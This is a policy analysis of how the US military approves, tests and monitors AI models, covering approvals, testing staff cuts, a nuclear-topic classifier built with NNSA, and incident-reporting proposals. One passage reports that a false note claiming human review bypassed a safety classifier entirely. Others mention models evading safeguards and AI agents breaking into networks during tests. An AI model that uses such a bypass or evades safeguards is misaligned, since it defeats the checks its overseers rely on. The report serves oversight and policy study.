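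Authorization to operate is the approval that most directly controls whether a model runs on a government network. The official who signs it reviews the system's security controls, the results of tests on those controls and a list of known weaknesses, then accepts the remaining risk. The review covers matters such as who can log in, how the system encrypts data and how quickly staff install security patches, so a model could pass all of these checks even if it invented half its sources.

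New versions make this limitation more serious. If a developer replaces one model with another on the same servers, with the same users and connections, security staff could reasonably treat the change as a routine software update, even though the model's answers may change a lot. Holland & Knight also describe efforts to let one organisation quickly accept another's authorization. This avoids needless repeat security checks, but a headquarters could also adopt a model that another office uses for paperwork and use it for something riskier without anyone rechecking its accuracy.

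The commander makes the last decision. The White House memorandum of 5 June makes commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring that the use of AI complies with privacy and civil liberties law. A commander knows the mission and can forbid a use that looks too risky. But he has no practical way to measure a model's error rate, and because the tool arrived on an approved network, he may assume that someone else has measured it. He may also have little time. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI targeting could move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

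### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons get closer attention because senior officials have to examine the system itself. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains guidelines meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a weapon needs approval before formal development from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It also needs a second approval before operational use, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

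According to Senator Ruben Gallego's summary in a letter to Hegseth (2026), the procedures should ensure that the weapon functions as intended, operates only within a set area, allows someone to stop it, and withstands an enemy's attempts to manipulate it. Testers can check each of these, so this is the only approval in the chain that clearly depends on evidence about the system's behaviour.

The directive exempts from the review certain autonomous defensive weapons that an operator supervises, such as those protecting bases and ships from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. A laser that defends sleeping soldiers against drones, one of the two scenarios Michael says he put to Anthropic, might be exempt.

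Any of the reviewing officials can also ask the deputy secretary to waive the review because of an "urgent military need". Under the 2026 defence authorization act, the Department must notify Congress in writing within 30 days of a waiver, stating the reason, the weapon and how long the waiver should last. Troops could therefore be using the weapon for weeks before Congress knows. Basumallik and colleagues propose a second notice whenever a waiver lasts longer than expected, because an open-ended one might otherwise continue for years without attention.

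For language models, the larger gap is that the directive covers weapons but not advice. A model that ranks targets for an officer to approve is a decision aid, so it normally needs no senior review, even if the officer spends only seconds on each target. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorization bill would change this by extending the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

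The June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No new version seems to have appeared in public by early December, though an unpublished one may exist. The Department must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but the briefing can be private, so members of Congress may know more than the public.

Taking longer over the revision might improve it. Gallego doubted that 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops, and the House bill would allow a year. The House committee also specified more of the revision's content than Trump did, including procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The Senate committee's version is much more detailed, but Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear whether the waiver procedure would be kept.

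### Thirty days from public release

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for all these approvals to go faster. It directs the Department's AI office, CDAO, to arrange with suppliers for the newest models to be available for use within 30 days of public release. According to Holland & Knight, this "AI model parity" will be a primary criterion in future purchases. The 30-day target is therefore more a test of suppliers than a deadline for each model, but a company that regularly took three months would be at a disadvantage.

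The 30-day rule allows about 21 working days for testing. In the example of the summarising tool, repeating the check of 630 drafts would take each juror about 13 working days, so it would fit if the drafts were ready soon after release. The three-week trial with analysts would not fit after the check, although the two could partly overlap. Grading 3,000 summaries would take each juror more than 12 weeks. The rule therefore leaves time for a quick check that a new version is no worse at a familiar task, but not for gathering strong evidence that serious errors are very rare.

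Testers could gain time by starting earlier. If a developer submits a model for government review a month before release, the Department could run its own tests during that month. The Department would need the developer's consent and early access to the version the military will use.

The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute and escalate other problems for immediate resolution. Its list of "blockers" includes authorizations to operate, test and evaluation, certification, and slow contracting, hiring and data sharing. Some of these are probably just obstacles. For example, making a program office fill in the same security form repeatedly does not improve safety. But listing testing among the blockers treats it mainly as a cause of delay.

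The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it cannot waive the legal requirement that major weapon programs complete operational testing before full production. It can presumably waive the DOT&E manual on testing AI, which is Department policy. It is unclear whether the board could also waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which has its own waiver procedure. Congress must be told about waivers of the directive, but there seems to be no general duty to tell it about the board's waivers. Writing the directive's rules into law, as the congressional committees are considering, would prevent the board from waiving them.

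CDAO must also measure how fast the strategy's leading projects deploy AI and report the results monthly. Holland & Knight list no matching monthly report on serious errors. The strategy calls for "objectivity benchmarks" as another purchasing criterion, but these appear to concern bias more than accuracy. Project leaders who must explain slow deployment but not error rates have an incentive to shorten testing.

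### The costs of delay and of haste

Hegseth's strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model does what its developers and users intend. The Department argues that rival armed forces are also adopting AI and that the side that decides more slowly will lose people. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that defence officials want AI to shorten decision cycles against opposing militaries. The June memorandum adds that AI can protect troops and allow precise operations that harm fewer civilians, which would mean that delay also harms civilians.

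The argument for faster approval is strongest when a tool replaces something worse. While testers examine a new model, soldiers keep using the old one or do the work by hand, and both produce errors. Each version can be much more reliable than the last, so slow approval can keep soldiers on a less reliable one. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, call it a "now-familiar point" that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries can, but they propose improving legal reviews of weapons rather than abandoning them.

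Critics respond that hasty deployment kills people too. Gallego warned that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also said an enemy could trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident on an ally's territory, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials to request an investigation, concerned that the preference for adoption over governance may already have led to faulty AI-assisted operations, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

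Both sides are right that the error they warn about kills people, so whether to test first depends on numbers that neither has published. Suppose a tool that warns troops of approaching drones would save two lives a month, and a full test takes three months. Waiting for the test would lose six lives that the tool would have saved. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would kill 30 people before anyone noticed it, and that the test would find such a flaw two times in three. On average the test would save two lives, fewer than the delay loses, so it would do more harm than good. If the chance of a flaw were 40%, the test would save eight lives and be worth the delay. At 30%, it would save as many lives as the delay loses.

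This example overstates the case for speed, because most of the Department's AI tools do not save lives every month. Delaying a tool that drafts logistics memos wastes working hours. The example also overstates the case for testing before use, because the Department does not have to choose between full use and none. It could give the drone detector to two bases in the first month, keep the existing alarms running, and test it there. This would reduce the harm from both delay and undetected flaws, although a rare flaw could still go unnoticed at only two bases.

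According to Basumallik and colleagues, Congress required a security framework for AI contractors in section 1513 of the 2026 authorization act, and the Department must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefits of reducing the risks when it applies the framework. They doubt that the Department will give both sides equal attention, given the strategy's slogan that "speed wins".

### Half as many testing staff

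The Department had already cut DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. The Department expected to save more than $300 million a year, far more than 48 salaries, so most of the saving presumably came from contracts. Hegseth said he made the cuts because a review had found the office doing redundant work that no law required.

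Some of that work may well have been redundant, since the military services run their own operational tests and DOT&E mostly oversees them. But the cut came just before the Department gave frontier models to most of its workforce. With half the people, the office now has to write the missing procedures for generative AI and oversee weapons that contain more software. GAO found that the office was overloaded, which suggests that the cuts removed more than duplicate work. The 30-day rule also increases the demand for tests, because each new version needs at least a short one.

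### Congress asks for a common assessment

Section 1533 of the 2026 authorization act, which became law in December 2025, is the most direct attempt to fill the gap in the chain of approvals. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Department to set up a team that will write a standard way of assessing AI models, including standards for performance, test procedures and how long a result stays valid. It sets these deadlines:

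| Date | Duty |
| --- | --- |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the organisations that will lead on each area of AI use |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team, after choosing a successor |

The Department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four duties. Basumallik and colleagues consider the timetable slow for a field in which companies release new models many times a year, though they acknowledge that Congress sometimes makes the opposite mistake and sets deadlines that agencies cannot meet. Under the 30-day rule, a supplier that released a model every two months could deliver eight or nine versions between the January strategy and the framework's completion.

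Some provisions of the law could make assessment faster. The team must match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the use, so a memo-drafting tool could get a light check while a strike-planning tool gets a thorough one. The team must also create procedures for accepting other agencies' assessments. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested a model's resistance to attack, the Department could use that result and spend its own time testing the model on military tasks.

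The definition of a "major" system is too narrow. A system qualifies only if at least 500 people in the Department use it each year, it supports operations or other official functions, and it is connected to an information system whose failure would do serious harm. GenAI.mil easily meets the first condition, but a classified tool that forty officers use to choose targets would not, however dangerous its mistakes. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may have few users, and suggest that Congress ask how the Department will assess them. The user threshold would make more sense if it did not apply to systems that help plan the use of force.

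Independence is another problem, because the people who choose the models and want them in use would write the standards for judging them. The head of CDAO leads the team, and the strategy makes CDAO responsible for speeding up deployment. The other members named in the law include technology officers, the military services' chief buyers and the under secretary for research and engineering, Michael's post. DOT&E is not on the list, although the secretary can add it. The listed members know the systems well, but an office with no stake in a purchase would find it easier to fail a system.

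In October Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill to give the Department more evidence from suppliers with AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, these companies would have to disclose past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or acted without being asked, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a serious security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a material weakness or worrying behaviour. Gillibrand said the Department was moving toward deployment "without commonsense guardrails in place". The reports would help officials decide which models to test harder, but suppliers would still decide what counts as worrying.

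### The June memorandum's deadlines

The memorandum of 5 June gave the national security agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to produce two documents on assurance. One is a set of standard methods for testing AI, including ways to confirm that a system meets requirements and to keep a high-security system working over time. The other is a joint strategy for managing AI risk, with guidance on basic security practices. White House advisers review both documents before publication, and officials may classify the test methods, so the agencies could have met the deadline without the public seeing either document.

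By the same date, the agencies had to change their purchasing procedures to allow "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from several suppliers. The memorandum requires rigorous testing in general terms, but it does not require a model to pass tests under the new methods before an agency uses it. An agency could install a model in September, receive the common test methods in October and apply them only later. The memorandum also calls for a plan that would include a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

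Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, sees the memorandum as part of a more cautious policy, citing its passages on testing and its ban on unlawful surveillance, but Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The second reading fits better overall. Banning surveillance that is already unlawful adds little, and the memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum and its guidance, which required agencies to test high-impact uses of AI in realistic conditions. Whether the new policy is more cautious than the old one now depends largely on what the new test methods contain.

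The memorandum defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Under that definition, an official cannot sensibly call a model reliable without stating the task and the conditions. An authorization to operate does not require the official to state either.

### Who signs in Britain

Britain's Ministry of Defence put many of the equivalent duties into one directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for whether its projects follow the ministry's ethical principles. Every project needs an ethical risk assessment, and more serious risks need more senior approval.

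Those principles include reliability, human responsibility, understanding of the system and the reduction of bias and harm. An official who approves a British summarising tool should therefore see evidence about its errors and about how people will work with it. In the United States, the official who signs the authorization to operate does not have to consider either. Where a system could endanger life, British rules also require a safety case, much like the assurance cases in the American guidebooks, and a named senior person is responsible for the risk.

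Britain also has a firmer legal basis for reviewing weapons than the United States. It has ratified Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty but carries out similar reviews as a matter of policy. In both countries, the lawyers reviewing a weapon need test results to know what it does.

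JSP 936 is ministry policy, so a British government in a hurry could relax it as easily as the Department of War can change its manuals. An officer who owes his promotion to the people who want a system may also approve it too readily. The main advantage of the British arrangement is that after a failure, investigators would know who signed and could ask what evidence that officer had about the system's reliability.

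## How safeguards are improved after deployment

Testers can only test situations they think of. Once thousands of people use a model, they make requests nobody planned for, and some reveal faults in its safeguards. Altman's promise to work through the open problems slowly with the Department depends on someone noticing and correcting these faults.

Developers usually improve safeguards in a cycle. They release a system to a few users, look for failures, change the safeguard that failed, test the change and release the system more widely. Suppose a military hospital with 200 staff tries a model whose classifier blocks help with chemical weapons. Within six weeks the classifier has blocked 40 questions about treating nerve-agent casualties. The hospital sends these to the developer, which uses 20 to train a new classifier and keeps the other 20 to test it. The developer also checks that the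 new classifier still blocks 300 requests for help with making nerve agents. If the results are good, the developer releases the model to three more hospitals.

A developer can do nearly all of this alone on a public service. On a classified network, the cycle works only if the Department and the developer share what they know, because the Department has the conversations and the developer knows how to retrain the classifier. Both may lack the chemistry knowledge to tell which questions are dangerous.

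The Department opened GenAI.mil to all its intended users at once, without a limited release first. It restricted the platform to unclassified work, which limits the harm a failure can do, but any fault in a model's safeguards could affect every user from the first day.

### What the contracts provide for

The 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI allow much of the necessary exchange. The table shows the tasks most relevant to safeguards, as The Intercept described them in September 2026. All four agreements include every task except the last, which comes from OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February.

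| Task | How it could improve safeguards | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Department gives companies benchmark datasets for military uses | Companies can find failures before soldiers do | Companies can fit their models to questions they have seen |
| Officials brief companies on missions and threats | Companies can write more realistic tests | A briefing describes the work but not how the model fails at it |
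| Company engineers and policy experts hold tabletop exercises with the Department | Players can discover failures without harming anyone | Players may be more alert than they are in daily work |
| Companies forecast the risks of their next models | Testers can prepare before a model arrives | The companies are judging their own products |
| OpenAI engineers work in military headquarters | They can see failures that no log records | Their main job is to make the system useful |

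The benchmark datasets could help the most, because without them developers have to guess what military work looks like. It is unclear whether the Department reserves some questions for its own testers, as DOT&E's manual requires for other kinds of AI.

The Department hoped these exchanges would allow "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. That phrase could include repairing a safeguard, but it mainly describes making the models more useful. None of the tasks The Intercept describes requires a company to measure how often its safeguards fail or to repeat a test after changing them. Later versions of the agreements added tasks, but the government blacked out their descriptions and OpenAI's section on oversight, so the redacted text may contain such requirements.

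Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the companies' stated limits on military use, because the companies had agreed to build "autonomous systems" long before they announced red lines on autonomous weapons. However, "autonomous systems" could also include a supply drone or a software agent that sorts reports, so the wording alone does not show that any company broke its own rule.

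The documents are also plans, so they do not show which exercises took place, what failures the players found or whether any company changed a safeguard as a result.

### Talks in March and August 2026

When OpenAI published its amended surveillance wording on 2 March, it also said the Department planned to convene a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and the Department's own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to discuss new AI abilities, privacy and national security. The membership makes sense because changing a safeguard on a classified network can require the developer, the cloud provider and the government to cooperate. But the announcement gave no date, agenda or promise to publish anything, and it is unclear what the group has done since.

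According to the Institute for Law & AI, the 2026 defence authorization act requires an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior defence officials, which will set policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks. If reports of failures reach the committee, it could turn lessons from one command into rules for every command.

On 4 August White House staff met companies to discuss a newly completed voluntary framework for examining advanced models before release. The June executive order had called for the framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was expected to set rules for government access to models up to 30 days before release, including rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and protection against insiders. Only participating companies would see it. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*,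 reported that lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

It is reasonable for the executive order to classify the benchmarks for cyber abilities, because publishing them could help an attacker or let a developer train a model to do well on them. It is harder to see why the rules on confidentiality and access should also be secret. The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

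Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework, or the August talks about it, improved any safeguard. The framework deals with models before release, so a developer would also learn little from it about how a model later fails when used in a headquarters.

### A classifier for nuclear questions

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, have gone through most of the cycle in public. In April 2024, NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in such an environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot programme also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run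 until February 2025.

After a year of such tests, the two organisations started building a classifier. NNSA supplied a list of signs that distinguish work on nuclear weapons from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, written at a classification level that let Anthropic's team use it. Anthropic then turned the list into a program that scores conversations as they happen.

NNSA and Anthropic could not test the classifier on real material, because NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' conversations. Anthropic instead took example prompts from NNSA and generated similar ones, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic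 adjusted the classifier in response, and they repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which implies that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. If there were 300 in total, only about 81 were harmless, which is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless nuclear conversations would have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of 81. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had already used some of these prompts to adjust the classifier, which would inflate the scores.

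By the time it announced the project, Anthropic was experimentally running the classifier on some of Claude's traffic. When news from the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some of their conversations. A separate review step, in which software summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

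Anthropic also promised to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It is unclear how many have adopted it, or whether Anthropic later extended the classifier to all of Claude's traffic.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the project's announcement on 21 August 2025, 16 months after the first tests. That is much slower than the Department's 30-day target for new models. A second, similar project should be faster, because Anthropic found that the hardest part was getting a security agency and a private company to work together, and they now know how to do that.

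Anthropic could recognise the false alarms about the Middle East because it could examine the flagged conversations. On Claude Gov, it could see neither the conversations nor the monitor's scores. If similar false alarms had occurred there, someone in the government would have had to notice the pattern and tell the company.

### Why lawful targeting is harder to judge

Requests for help with building a nuclear weapon usually contain signs of their purpose, such as particular materials, measurements or methods. NNSA's specialists know these signs, which change slowly. A false alarm in monitoring takes a reviewer a few minutes to check. NNSA also had no obvious reason to want a lenient classifier, because it was used to monitor the public, not NNSA.

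None of this is true of targeting. If an officer asks a model for the best time to attack a factory at certain coordinates, the request reads the same whether the building is a factory or a school wrongly recorded as one. Experienced lawyers who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

Invented test prompts would not solve the problem. NNSA could label a prompt as concerning or harmless by reading it, but a lawyer could label a targeting request only after someone had made up the surrounding facts. In a real operation, the classifier would not have the information to determine which set of facts was true. As with surveillance, the Department would also be helping to police its own conduct.

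A more promising safeguard would check the facts behind the request. Software could compare each proposed target with recent images and a list of protected sites, and return the target to an analyst if it was last confirmed more than a month ago. A language model could search recent reports for evidence that contradicts the target record. These checks could catch some of the mistakes that make an attack unlawful, but they would not establish that the attack was lawful.

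### The record of use

Public accounts of GenAI.mil are mostly about productivity. One official told Vincent in September that he used the platform for anything he could, although it was "not perfect", and that he would not meet staff about a piece of work unless they had run it through AI at least once. Another, who worked much faster at home with Claude, warned against overselling the Department's progress. Neither described a wrong answer that caused trouble or a safeguard that failed. The first official's rule also makes the number of users a poor measure of the tool's usefulness, because some staff use it to meet his requirement.

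The use of Claude in the Iran campaign raises more serious questions. US Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that US forces, using a platform that runs Claude, struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This is an average of one target every 86 seconds, though planners had probably prepared many of them long before the strikes. The reports do not show how many targets Claude helped to identify or how closely anyone checked its work.

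An elementary school in the town of Minab was among the buildings hit on that first day, 28 February. The Next Web gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths in all, many of them children. In March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that the school had been on an American target list. One person familiar with the strike said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was a target, and did not know whether US forces had hit the school by mistake or had confused the two buildings.

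Nobody has shown that AI contributed to the error. US officials thought it unlikely, according to New York Times reporting that Science Friday cited. In June Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, which he called "a really terrible thing", but that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. Amnesty International USA accused him of shifting blame to the military and complained that the public still had no further information about AI's possible role in the targeting. It also argued that the Department should have known the building was a school, since outside organisations had quickly verified that it was one.

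If Amodei is right about the policy, a model could help cause a disaster like this without crossing any of the companies' red lines. Identifying targets for a person to approve was a permitted use, so safeguards that detect only forbidden uses would not catch it.

The missing information is also needed to choose a repair. If an old database listed the school as a factory, the Department needs to check the age of its records, and changing Claude would not help. If Claude confused two nearby buildings, Anthropic needs the original request and images to turn the error into a test. If the model's output indicated doubt and an officer missed it, the designers should change the screen or commanders should allow more time. If no model was involved, work on the model would distract from the cause.

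Smaller failures can also go unreported to the developer. Suppose a model writes 10,000 summaries a month, and 200 contain a serious error. Users notice 100 of these errors and report 20, and officials pass five of the reports to the developer. The developer changes the model, and the next month it receives three reports. The change may have worked, but a difference of two could easily be chance, or users may have got tired of reporting.

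User reports reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for, but they are a poor way to measure whether a repair worked. A random check gives a much clearer answer. If reviewers read 2,000 randomly chosen summaries before the change and 2,000 after it, and the number with serious errors falls from 40 to 24, a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. The Department could share the two error counts with a developer without releasing any classified summaries.

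### Whether companies should assess their own risks

According to the contracts, companies are asked for risk forecasts because they have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of what is coming next. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute disputes this. She told The Intercept that the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and tended to emphasise risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race, or speculative ones, such as human extinction. She also questioned whether companies whose agents had broken into other firms' networks during tests were fit to help build guardrails. In her view, letting AI companies decide what counts as a risk when lives are at stake subverts democracy.

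Her point about incentives is strong. A company gives the Department a reason to buy more AI when it warns of a rival country's progress, but may lose a sale when it reports a weakness in its own product. However, companies do sometimes disclose embarrassing information. The public learned of many of the break-ins she mentions because OpenAI and Anthropic reported them.

Anthropic reports that government testers from the United States and Britain found weaknesses in its classifiers that its own staff had missed, both before and after deployment. In one case, a false note saying that a human had reviewed the material was enough to bypass the classifier entirely. Anthropic fixed the problem. People often argue that only the developer knows the model well enough, and Anthropic made a version of this argument in its negotiations. Developers do have the training data, the internal test results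 and early versions of the next model, but the testers' findings show that the argument goes too far.

That weakness would be particularly serious on a military network, where documents often record approvals by lawyers or commanders. A classifier that accepts these records as proof is easy to fool, but one that ignores them will block legitimate work. Outside testers found the flaw because they had access to the system and the developer's cooperation. Developers should therefore be required to use their knowledge to help independent assessors, not to replace them.

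The nuclear project divided the work sensibly. NNSA decided what was dangerous and checked the labels, and Anthropic built the classifier. For military uses, companies could still forecast risks and suggest tests. An office with no stake in selling the model or deploying it quickly could then choose the tests and publish whatever results it can.

It is not obvious which office should evaluate models for military use. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, and has renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By November the administration had apparently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that month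 that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. An evaluator that answers to the White House may find it hard to fail a model the White House wants the military to adopt.

According to the law firm Mintz (2026), Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, while California and New York require only disclosure. Audits of the public versions could reveal weaknesses that the government versions share. But a state auditor would probably have no access to classified networks, where the model, its filters and its users may all be different.

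### Reporting incidents

In May 2026 a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a programme to collect reports of AI failures across the Department of Defense. The law firm Wiley's alert, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), notes that no federal programme comprehensively monitors such incidents. The proposal would put one official in charge of recording and analysing them and making sure someone corrects the cause.

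The definition of an incident is broad and includes any event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved guardrails, or performs materially worse. A model mistaking a school for a factory would count as an incident even if an analyst caught the error in time. Recording near misses is useful because they are usually more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults. The programme would also record vulnerabilities, weaknesses that could affect a mission or lead to unauthorised behaviour even if they have not yet done so.

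Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could make protected reports, with procedures for handling classified and proprietary information. But the protection for companies is weak. Under the draft, a report made in good faith would not "on the basis of that report alone" lead to adverse contract action, but the Department could still act if it had another reason. After the appeals court counted Claude's built-in restrictions against Anthropic, a supplier might hesitate to report that its classifier had blocked an urgent request. Wiley also expects that contractors may become less willing to share unfinished models with the government.

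The draft also leaves open who must report and what counts as harm. If reporting is voluntary, the number of reports will depend partly on how much each unit trusts the system, and the most careful unit could appear to have the worst model. The House Armed Services Committee print also includes a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for AI models, so the Department might have to begin collecting reports just as new models start arriving faster.

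The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, defines incidents largely in terms of security and unexpected behaviour. Its list includes theft of a model's weights, tampering with safety filters or monitoring systems, and behaviour the developer had not already disclosed, such as deception or evading safeguards. An ordinary misidentification fits this list less easily than it fits the House definition.

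Her bill does more to preserve evidence. Before the Department could use AI to support lethal targeting, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the system keeps logs good enough for an investigation and that someone will monitor it continuously. With those logs, investigators could establish whether a model had contributed to a strike like the one in Minab, what it had recommended and what the officer saw before approving the target. The two proposals would work better together, because the House programme would help only if someone reported the case, and people may not know that a model was involved.

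Congress had enacted neither by 8 December, when the House and Senate each released a version of the 2027 defence authorization act. The two versions still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), and it was unclear whether the final act would create the incident programme.
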